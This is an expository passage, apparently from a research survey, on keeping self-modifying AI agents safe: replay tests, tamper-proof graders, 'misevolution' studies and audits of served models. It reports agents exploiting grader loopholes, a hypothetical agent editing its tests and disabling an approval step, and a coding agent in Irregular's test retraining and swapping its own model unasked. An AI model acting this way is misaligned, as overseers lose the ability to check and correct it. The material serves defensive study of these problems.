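The patch added 177 lines across three files. When a tool returns data about several items at once, the new code adds a hint on how to use it. The patch also blocks a type of shell command that combines several lookups, so that the agent makes each lookup separately. If a user's existing tasks depended on combined commands, the block could break those tasks, and none of the four audits would show it.

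The health checks and the four tasks left several things unexamined:

- tasks that OpenClaw had previously completed correctly;
- work that depends on a user's existing conversations and memories;
- the quality of answers under live traffic;
- whether the agent still respected its permissions and refused harmful requests;
- anything that went wrong after the supervisor had committed the swap.

Nor did the experiment test the user's judgement, because the software approved the swap automatically.

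In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, a later paper by an overlapping team, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that an agent updated by MOSS may do worse on tasks it used to complete. They calculate how much a repair must improve the failing work to outweigh such losses. Let Z be the share of the agent's work that fails, g the average gain on that work, and d the average size of the change, up or down, on the rest. The agent's overall score is certain to rise if Zg > (1 − Z)d.

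For example, if tasks like the four audits make up 5% of an agent's work, a gain of 0.357 on those tasks raises the overall average by about 0.018. An average loss of 0.019 on the other 95% would cancel that increase.

The paper proposes a rule with two conditions. The measured gain on failed tasks must exceed one threshold, and the average change on previously successful tasks must stay below another. The thresholds must also allow for sampling error. The rule protects the overall average, but an agent can still lose a particular ability. An average change of 0.02 could mean that the agent fell from a perfect score to zero on 2% of the tasks and stayed the same on the rest.

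*ScienceClaw* (2026), a system for scientific work, makes a repair permanent only if it works on the task that prompted it and also improves the whole program's results on independent tasks.

### Replaying what used to work

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a system that replays protected cases before it accepts a change. Their agent rewrites only its operating rules, which are text, but an operator could apply the same test to a code patch.

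A separate service scores the agent's work after each turn. When progress stalls or falls sharply and a second set of measures confirms a fault, the harness saves the session and notifies the agent. The agent examines what happened and writes a new rule. The harness then replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and at most two protected cases, with the proposed rule in force. It subtracts each session's original score from its replay score and accepts the rule if both of these conditions hold:

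- The measure that the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session.
- No measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file and proposes a rule to check the path before any destructive action. When the failed session is replayed with the rule, its score for correct tool use rises from 0.40 to 0.70. In one protected case, the task-completion score falls from 0.90 to 0.87, which is within the margin. In the other, it falls from 0.85 to 0.78, which exceeds the margin, so the harness would reject the rule even if the failed session had improved more.

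The researchers ran the harness with four models on tasks involving everyday consumer apps, command lines and customer service. The harness rejected 383 rules based on replay. Of these, 211 (55%) helped with the failure that prompted them but damaged something that had worked. The other 172 did not help with the failure that prompted them.

The harness also accepted 420 rules after replay. In total, 631 rules improved their target, and one in three of them broke a protected case. A system that replayed only the original failure, as MOSS does, would have accepted all 631. Code patches may break protected cases more or less often than text rules, so this is not an estimate of MOSS's error rate.

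The count of 211 could be too low, because two protected cases cover very little of what an agent does, and the harness picks them regardless of their relevance to the new rule. The count could also be too high, because the agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next. A full replay compares four regular measures across five sessions, making 20 comparisons. If random variation alone gave each comparison an independent 3% chance of showing a drop of 0.05, the harness would reject a harmless rule 46% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat replays to see whether they gave the same verdict. Some losses far exceeded the 0.05 margin, however, including a fall of 0.60 in task completion.

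The harness compares the score from each replay with the score recorded when it first saved the session. If several rules each lowered the score on the same protected case by 0.02, the combined drop would eventually fail the test, as long as the harness kept replaying that case. But all previously accepted rules are also in force during the replay, so a new rule can get credit for an improvement that an earlier one made.

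### When no protected case is available

If the harness cannot replay a session, it puts the new rule into use and monitors the next three sessions. It accepts the rule if the original failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. This trial includes no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage to other work.

The test is also easy to pass. Without earlier data, the harness treats the failure as if it used to happen in every session, so one session without it is enough. If a failure occurs in half of all sessions and the new rule has no effect on it, the rule would still pass seven times out of eight. The harness accepted all 70 rules that the agents proposed on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that it could not replay.

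It is unclear how many other rules avoided a protected case. The agents proposed 2,306 rules in all. Tayebati and colleagues write that forward trials settled the rules that replay did not, which would be 1,503. But they list only 439 forward-trial events outside Terminal-Bench, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,433 rules left to explain.

Rules that pass individually can also cause harm together. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, GPT-5.6 Luna with the harness scored 0.017 higher than the same model without it in the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter. By then, its average number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too much text for the model to use well.

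The harness has a second check for this problem, which replays all the saved sessions with every accepted rule in force, but it did not prevent the decline. The saved sessions all came from diagnosed failures, while the decline consisted of small losses across all the tasks, and the check ignores any loss smaller than 0.05. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar problem with changes to the harness itself. When coding agents kept revising their harness for one type of software task after another, they lost much of their ability on the earlier types.

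Agents with the Self-Healing Harness scored higher than those without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. One was a rise from 0.701 to 0.723 for GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld. The harness increased the total cost by 72%. The experiment did not include a version that accepted every proposed rule immediately, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from rejecting bad rules.

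They also assume that the agent is not adversarial. Its tools do not let it edit the scoring service, the saved sessions or the record of accepted rules. But the design does not protect against an agent that finds a way around those limits, stores its changes somewhere else or writes a rule whose harm the scores do not measure.

### A grader that the agent cannot edit

An agent that can change its own tests could make any later change pass. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical sequence in which an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool permission to write data, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. A log that recorded all three as "self-improvement" would not show the loss of control.

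*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent designed to prevent this. The agent may propose changes to its prompts, tools, skills, working notes and even the procedure it uses to improve itself. A separate part of the system, the kernel, holds the graders, hidden test data, budget and version history. The agent works in containers that do not include the kernel's files, and the kernel rejects any proposal that changes even one byte of them.

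The kernel grades a proposed change on three tasks, such as writing a program to read data files, and on two held-out tasks meant to catch changes that suit only the first three. Neither set's average score may fall by more than 0.03, and the cost may not exceed 1.5 times the current version's. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review, since a sudden jump may mean the agent has found a way to cheat. MOSS's gain of 0.357 would have exceeded that limit.

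| | MOSS | Self-Healing Harness | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent changes | Harness code | Written rules | Prompts, tools, skills, notes and its improvement procedure |
| Tests before acceptance | The original failures | Similar failures and up to two protected cases, or a forward trial | Three tasks and two held-out tasks |
| Who scores the change | An external coding agent | A separate scoring service | The kernel |
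| Basis of comparison | The original failed transcripts | Scores recorded when each session was saved | The current version |

The Infinity Machine has the strongest protection against tampering but the least evidence about how well its tests work. The kernel has graded only one change the system derived from its own experience, a set of four notes on how to search for solutions. The notes raised the score on the first three tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000. They also doubled the cost, from $2.72 to $5.50, so the kernel rejected them. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself. The experiment also cannot show how often the tests would catch a harmful change.

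A grader can be flawed even if agents cannot edit it. The system's agents exploited weaknesses in the graders for its research problems four times without editing the graders. In one problem, the agents had to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. They moved four of its five adjustable numbers into the program as fixed constants, and the grader counted only the remaining one. The agents mentioned this loophole in their final message, where a reader would have seen it.

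In another run, an agent wrote the grader for a problem about sorting with as few comparisons as possible, where the record was 180 comparisons. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a worse solution with 186 comparisons received a perfect 1.0, while the record received 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel tested the grader on known examples, a second agent looked for ways to cheat it, and a third checked the final solution without seeing the grader. None of them caught the error. The error did no harm because no agent found a better solution than the record or submitted a worse one.

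The Infinity Machine's tests can also allow a gradual decline, because they compare each change only with the current version. A change that lowers the held-out score by 0.03 could pass, and the kernel would then compare the next change with the lower score. Ten such changes could lower the score by 0.30. An operator could prevent this by also comparing every new version's scores with those of the verified baseline.

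## Safety measured before and after agents change themselves

An agent that rewrites itself usually keeps a change because it improves the agent's work. The tests for improvement seldom check whether the agent still refuses harmful requests, so an agent can pass them all and still become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself unintentionally lead to harmful or unwanted behaviour. They looked for it in agents that change code by rewriting their workflows or building tools, and in agents that store memories as text or retrain their own weights.

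### Refusals lost to stored advice

The largest fall in refusals followed a change to an agent's memory, with no change to its code. SE-Agent, a coding agent, summarises what it learned from earlier attempts and reads the summary before later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of software repairs. They then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful programs, once with no memory and once with the strategies it had collected, using the same model weights both times. With the collected strategies, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

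Refusals fell by more than twice as much as successful attacks rose. With its memory, about a quarter of the agent's responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The fall in refusals alone would therefore exaggerate the harm, though it shows how much the agent's behaviour had changed.

The study compared no memory with a full one, so it doesn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of putting a long passage about coding before each request. The way the agent used the advice did matter, because refusals recovered to 66.9% when the researchers told the agent to treat the memories as references and decide for itself.

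In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history recorded past actions and the feedback they received. Seven models given these memories took actions that harmed the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases, while none did so without them. One medical agent, whose history favoured reassurance, recommended deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. The researchers wrote the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the 71.8% is not an estimate of how often ordinary memories mislead an agent.

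In another experiment, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and was tested with ten queries after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable at first but became much less safe in the test after conversation 60. Shortly before that test, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. An operator who tests such an agent once a month could miss a change like this for weeks.

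### A workflow that discards refusals

AFlow is a program that improves an agent's workflow, which it represents as code. Shao and colleagues started with a workflow that called Qwen2.5-72B once, and let AFlow revise it 20 times using scores on short programming exercises. The best version asked the model for three answers and added a step that selected one. This seemingly harmless change reduced the refusal rate on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malicious code, from 36.3% to 5.6%.

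The selection step tended to choose more detailed answers. In one case, it chose a program that carried out the harmful behaviour over one that only simulated it. Selection could reduce the refusal rate from 36.3% per answer to 4.8% per request if the three answers were independent and the step chose a refusal only when all three were refusals. The answers are not really independent, because they respond to the same request, so the close match with 5.6% may be partly luck.

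The table shows the results of both RedCode-Gen tests. The last column shows the results after the researchers added a safety instruction to the selection step or, for SE-Agent, the instruction to treat memories as references.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SE-Agent's memory (text) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
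| AFlow's workflow (code) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither instruction restored the original behaviour. More than half of the attacks already succeeded against AFlow's starting workflow, but the experiment is still the most direct evidence in the study that changing harness code can remove refusals while the model stays the same.

### Reused tools and retrained weights

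To study tools, the researchers gave agents two similar tasks in a row for each of 25 kinds of security flaw. The first was ordinary, such as extracting an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool. The second contained a trap, such as an archive with a file path that led outside the folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. The rate of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the highest for any single model.

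In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the tool contained the flaw. In the others, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. These results concern code but do not measure a loss of safety, because the experiment had no comparison agent that wrote new code for the second task. Such an agent might have made the same mistakes.

Agents were also poor at rejecting malicious code in other people's projects. The researchers hid such code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the 371 samples. Telling that model to assess each project's safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%.

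The experiments on weights used models that train themselves. In Absolute-Zero, for example, a model writes coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model tested gave fewer safe answers after this training, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the customer-service agent's sudden change. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

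A model can also edit its weights without training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8% this way. The tests covered only mathematics, so the effect on refusals is unknown. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced like this. Even a small edit can have a large effect. In another experiment the newspaper describes, GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights.

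### Two updates that look identical to a verifier

AFlow selected its workflow by scores on programming exercises, which did not measure refusals, so a stricter pass mark on the same exercises would not have helped. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of this problem.

A verifier is the rule or model that decides whether to keep an update. Let r(u) be all the information the verifier receives about an update u, such as its score and the number of steps it took. Updates u and v are verifier-equivalent if r(u) = r(v). Any decision rule g that uses only this information gives g(r(u)) = g(r(v)), so it accepts both updates or rejects both. If one is safe and the other harmful, no change to the rule's threshold can make it accept the safe update and reject the harmful one.

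In one example from Duan and colleagues, a small program should cross a grid to a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The verifier receives only the task score and the number of steps. Four possible updates each scored 50 in five steps, but two left the sushi alone and received a hidden safety score of 50, while two displaced it and received zero. They ran every candidate program in six grid environments, and in four of them found programs with the same score and step count but different safety scores. The verifier cannot detect these differences, and MOSS's four health checks have the same limitation.

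DoppelVet adds a comparison before an update becomes permanent:

1. It copies the agent's current state and runs the proposed update on a fixed set of tasks.
2. It looks for other updates that give the verifier identical information, and picks the one whose visible behaviour differs most from the proposal.
3. It shows a language model both runs and asks whether the proposal is riskier than the alternative. It asks again with the runs in the opposite order and averages the two risk scores.
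4. It keeps the proposal if the risk is low enough and the update passes a set of fixed checks. If it finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

The comparison helps because harm can be hard to recognise in a single run. A reviewer who sees the program displace the sushi may assume this was unavoidable, until they see it reach the destination in a second run without touching the sushi.

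Duan and colleagues tested the method on 464 small programs in the grid environments. Each program went through ten rounds of updates, and every accepted update became the starting point for the next round. They turned off monitoring and rollback to measure the effect of the acceptance rule alone. A program counted as degraded if any accepted version had a lower hidden safety score than the original.

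| Who decides whether to keep an update | Accepted a harmful update | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The system's original rule | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| A model that sees only the proposal's run | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four model critics that see only the proposal's run | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0.00% |

The number of degraded programs fell from 141 (30.39%) to two (0.43%). A model given only the proposal's run reduced the rate to 10.78%, so much of the improvement did not require a comparison. Adding the comparison removed nearly all the remaining cases. Under the original rule, about three-quarters of the degraded programs had recovered by the end, so an operator who tested only the final version would have missed the degradation.

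The benefit also depended on the model making the judgement. Duan and colleagues measured how often each model would give a randomly chosen harmful update a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Across nine models on the grid programs, the average rose from 76.2% to 94.0% with DoppelVet. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% without it and 99.6% with it.

These programs are code, but far simpler than an agent's harness. The researchers could list every possible program, which nobody could do for the alternatives to MOSS's 177-line patch, and each environment came with a hidden safety score. DoppelVet also needs to copy and replay the agent's state, which is difficult when the agent has already sent messages or changed records elsewhere. It only judges updates relative to each other, so if both are unsafe, the one it chooses can still be unacceptable.

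The results for written memories were much weaker. Duan and colleagues used DoppelVet to choose between pairs of memories for agents in simulated retail and airline customer service. The number of conversations with policy violations fell from 40 of 176 (22.7%) to 34 (19.3%). In the 24 cases where the choice of memory affected the number of violations, DoppelVet picked the safer memory 16 times and the original verifier 11 times. Choosing at random in those 24 cases would produce 16 or more safer picks about one time in 13.

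### An agent that replaced its own model

DoppelVet can review only the updates that pass through it. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a test by the AI lab Irregular in which a coding agent changed its own model while repairing another program. The agent ran on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and maintained an application that translated ordinary questions into "kelp", a query language the testers had invented. The testers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers, asked it to make sure the assistant handled kelp queries, and gave it full access to the command line.

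The agent fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) and put the new version into service instead of changing the application's code. Nobody had told it to train or replace a model. The agent ran on the same model as the application, so the new version would also choose the agent's later actions.

The change was to the model's weights, so an operator who reviewed only the application's code could have missed it. Testing only kelp queries would not have shown its effect on the coding agent. Irregular had also planted six made-up values in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them: an API key, an email address and a home address. In a related test, retraining removed a refusal that the testers had built into the model.

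TechRadar does not say how many attempts were made, so its account shows that an agent can do this but not how often it would. The instruction was also broad. Fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, and the agent had permission to do anything the command line allowed. An operator could prevent this by denying the agent write access to the model's weights. Running the application on a separate copy of the model would keep the change out of the agent itself, although the agent could still retrain that copy.

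### When the benchmark or the grader changes

The experiments so far rely on the test being sound and staying the same. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied attacks in which the attacker controls the benchmark that an agent uses to improve itself. They tested SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and a third self-modifying agent, Hyperagents. In successful attacks, the evolved agents wrote vulnerable code on clean tasks outside the benchmark, and often kept doing so after further evolution on clean benchmarks.

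The underlying models stayed fixed, so the contamination was in the agents' harnesses. In Hyperagents, it consisted of written instructions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it was a code tool that later versions reused, but the attack worked there only after the researchers altered one of the agent's internal prompts. Other attempts failed with certain models or types of vulnerability.

If an operator discovers that a benchmark is contaminated, it is safer to restore a version of the agent from before it used the benchmark, then test that version on separate tasks. The operator cannot rely on replacing the benchmark and letting the agent continue to evolve.

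Sometimes developers change the evaluator on purpose. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators improve together. The evaluator stays fixed during each phase. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace the old one if it does better on trusted examples with known answers. The system then removes the old evaluator's scores so that the next phase does not mix scores from two evaluators.

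This is a reasonable way to choose the next agent, but removing the old scores makes it harder to see how much the agent has changed since its original evaluation. As with Zara's reviewers, a change of evaluator can look like a change in the agent. An operator can separate the two effects by keeping frozen copies of the old and new agents and scoring each copy with both evaluators.

Suppose the verified baseline gave safe answers to 95% of test requests according to the old evaluator. The operator updates the agent and the evaluator together, and the new score is 96%. The full set of scores could look like this:

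| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verified baseline | 95% | 97% |
| Updated agent | 88% | 96% |

The reported score rose by one point, even though both evaluators rate the updated agent as less safe than the baseline. The new evaluator scores the baseline two points higher than the old one does, and it scores the updated agent one point below the baseline. With only the reported scores, the operator would see an improvement.

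If the old and new evaluators disagree on which agent is safer, a person has to examine the cases that they score differently. Even when they agree, they may be wrong, because both may share the same flaw. If the operator has stored the old agent's answers, the new evaluator can score them without running that agent again. But scoring the new agent's answers with the old evaluator requires a working copy of that evaluator, which the operator may be unable to get if a supplier has withdrawn its model.

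An agent that chooses its own tasks can also raise its average score by picking easier ones. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, counts agents that set their own goals or produce their own feedback as self-evolving. To keep agents from raising their scores this way, Jiang's framework evaluates each version on goals that the agent does not choose.

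### Applying laboratory rates to systems in service

SE-Agent's 20.6% attack success rate applies only to harmful requests. If one in 10,000 requests to a deployed agent were for harmful code, SE-Agent's rates would give 0.6 successful attacks per million requests before the agent acquired its memory and 20.6 after. That average would understate the risk from a determined attacker. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, someone who tried four times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 2.4% before the agent acquired its memory.

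Nobody can calculate the figure for a deployed agent without knowing what its users ask and what protections surround it. Monitors and permissions may stop some attacks. A deployed agent may also accumulate memories for months, whereas SE-Agent had three rounds. Shao and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the models varied considerably. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions in the experiment with written histories.

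Irregular predicts that agents in real use will find similar workarounds as companies deploy more of them. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many deployed agents have the necessary access and how many have used it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* found that laboratory studies of agents that revise and reuse their own improvement methods focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety limits still hold.

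An operator can get a more relevant figure by giving the same harmful requests to the verified baseline and the current system. A fall as large as SE-Agent's would be easy to detect. An agent with a true refusal rate of 54.4% would have about a 0.2% chance of refusing ten independent requests in a row. Smaller losses take much more testing to detect. If the refusal rate had fallen to 98%, the operator would need about 150 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

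## Comparing a deployed model's behaviour with its reference

An operator who rents a model usually has no frozen copy of it and cannot inspect its weights, but can still compare its answers with reference answers to the same prompts. If the developer has published the weights, the operator can produce the reference answers by running a copy of the model. For a closed model, the operator must have collected them from the same service at the time of the evaluation.

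### An early comparison of ChatGPT with itself

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed this in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change of guess looked like a loss of skill. On 500 composite numbers, the loss disappeared. The 84% and 51% figures must come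 from a different, mixed set, because a model that nearly always answers "composite" could not score 51% on primes alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected mainly that the study confused behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) with capability (what it can do with a suitable one). They found no evidence that GPT-4's capability had declined, but agreed that its behaviour had changed for certain prompts. That change matters to an operator whose application still sends the old prompts.

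Accuracy can be a poor way to detect a change in a model's behaviour. On a test with equal numbers of prime and composite numbers, a model that always answers "prime" and one that always answers "composite" both score 50%, yet they disagree on every question. Comparing their answers would reveal the difference.

### A two-sample test on text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample test. The operator collects several answers to each prompt from the reference and from the service, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. The operator sets the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

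The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, k(y, y′), by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

D = (average k between two reference answers) + (average k between two service answers) − 2 × (average k between a reference answer and a service answer).

D is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. If the service matches the reference, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and D is close to zero.

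Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and an animal, and each answer is two tokens long:

| Source | Four answers |
|---|---|
| Reference | red fox, red fox, red fox, red dog |
| Service | blue fox, blue fox, blue fox, blue dog |

The four reference answers form six pairs. All six match on colour and three match on animal, giving nine matches, an average of 1.5 per pair. The service's answers also average 1.5. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each source, none match on colour and ten match on animal, an average of 0.625. D is therefore 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75.

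To judge whether 1.75 is large, the operator pools the eight answers and divides them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. If the source made no difference, every division would be equally likely. Only two divisions, the real one and the same one with the groups exchanged, give a D of 1.75 or more. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, so the operator rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. A test with hundreds of answers has too many divisions to list, so the software tries a random selection of them.

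A grader that checked only the animal would have given both sources the same score. But D also misses some differences, because it compares one position at a time. Suppose the reference answers "red fox" half the time and "blue dog" the other half, while the service alternates between "red dog" and "blue fox". Each word is equally common in both, so D would average zero however many answers the operator collected.

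Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered. Their 25 prompts were short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, and each model continued each prompt about ten times, writing up to 50 tokens each time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4% against models that were watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their text) or quantised (stored with less precise weights to save memory). The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts did not involve code.

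They then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) from nine providers of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. A provider could reasonably use either 16-bit or 32-bit weights, so they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, one of the 11, was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. They disclose this in the paper and state that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

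A flag does not show what caused a difference or whether it is harmful. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token in reply and repeat this several times. They average each token's log probability at each of the two times they are comparing. Their statistic is the absolute difference between a token's two averages, averaged over all tokens. If two tokens average −0.5 and −1.2 at first and −0.6 and −1.1 later, the statistic is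 0.1. Shuffling the samples gives a p-value as before.

The study compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. The alterations, some of them very slight, were made by fine-tuning the models, adding noise or deleting weights. The middle column shows how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
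|---|---:|---:|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two methods overlap, so the methods differ more clearly in cost than in accuracy. The log probabilities could reveal a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods had trouble detecting small changes made through adapters.

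An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter threshold when they monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They reported a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three involved models with published weights.

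No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one change looks superficial, because on an endpoint run by Chutes the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The rule could also miss real changes, because it compares each day's samples with the next day's. If a provider moved its traffic to a new model over several weeks, the daily differences might never cross the threshold.

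Few services allow this kind of monitoring. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token version of the test.

### Providers that hide a substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied how a dishonest provider could serve a cheaper model without detection. Quantisation was hard to detect from text alone. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from its quantised version's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Llama-3 70B scored 78.17 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family, and the provider could change the answer with a line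 in the system prompt.

A provider can also use the substitute for only some requests. When Cai, Shi and colleagues tested a mix in which 20% of the answers came from a quantised model and the rest from the original, the power of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The power falls steeply because D estimates a squared distance. If a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected D is ρ² times its full value. At 20%, that is only 4%, while the random variation stays about the same. The operator would need roughly 25 times as many answers to regain the original power.

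Researchers have since applied and extended these tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass does not certify a provider, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit designed to detect a different model while ignoring small changes of settings. The audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a slight change of temperature (the setting that controls randomness) 8% of the time. It also flagged a change in reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) 61% of the time. That is a false alarm in an audit for fraud, but an operator comparing a service with its verified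 baseline would want to know about the change, because the settings are part of the baseline.

*API-TAIL* (2026) similarly notes that the null hypothesis includes many different distributions, because an honest provider serving the right model may choose its own temperature, default system prompt and inference software. The operator has to decide which of these differences are acceptable before running the test. Some services don't show the full text, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify a model from summaries of its reasoning alone.

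### The same weights at different vendors

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and sells access to the models. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company reported that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across vendors. Its verifier sends a fixed set of requests to a vendor and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

An engineer who ran the verifier on the published weights describes the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The requests produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's service but only 218 on vLLM. Three faults in the software around the model were responsible:

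- vLLM discarded a setting, so the prompt lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply.
- It converted empty messages into lists, and the template that assembles the prompt inserted the lists' programming notation into the text.
- Its parser rejected some tool calls because their labels did not follow the expected format exactly.

Even in this run, the server returned 3,997 responses to 4,000 requests, so a health check would have found nothing wrong.

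After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because the model tried to use tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with code that restricts which tokens the model can produce. Because the reference included this code, a vendor could not reproduce its behaviour with the published weights alone.

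*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the six checks in Moonshot's later Kimi Vendor Verifier. One confirms that the vendor enforces the right settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the poor scores that users reported. Another uses long mathematics answers to expose cache faults and quantisation losses that short tests miss. A test of one output token could also miss these faults. Running all six checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

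Moonshot, which competes with these vendors for customers, calls the differences between them "widespread" but gives no figures for individual vendors in that post. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses the same problem in another company's model. In a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored differently on the same mathematics exam depending on who hosted it.

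### Why identical weights can give different answers

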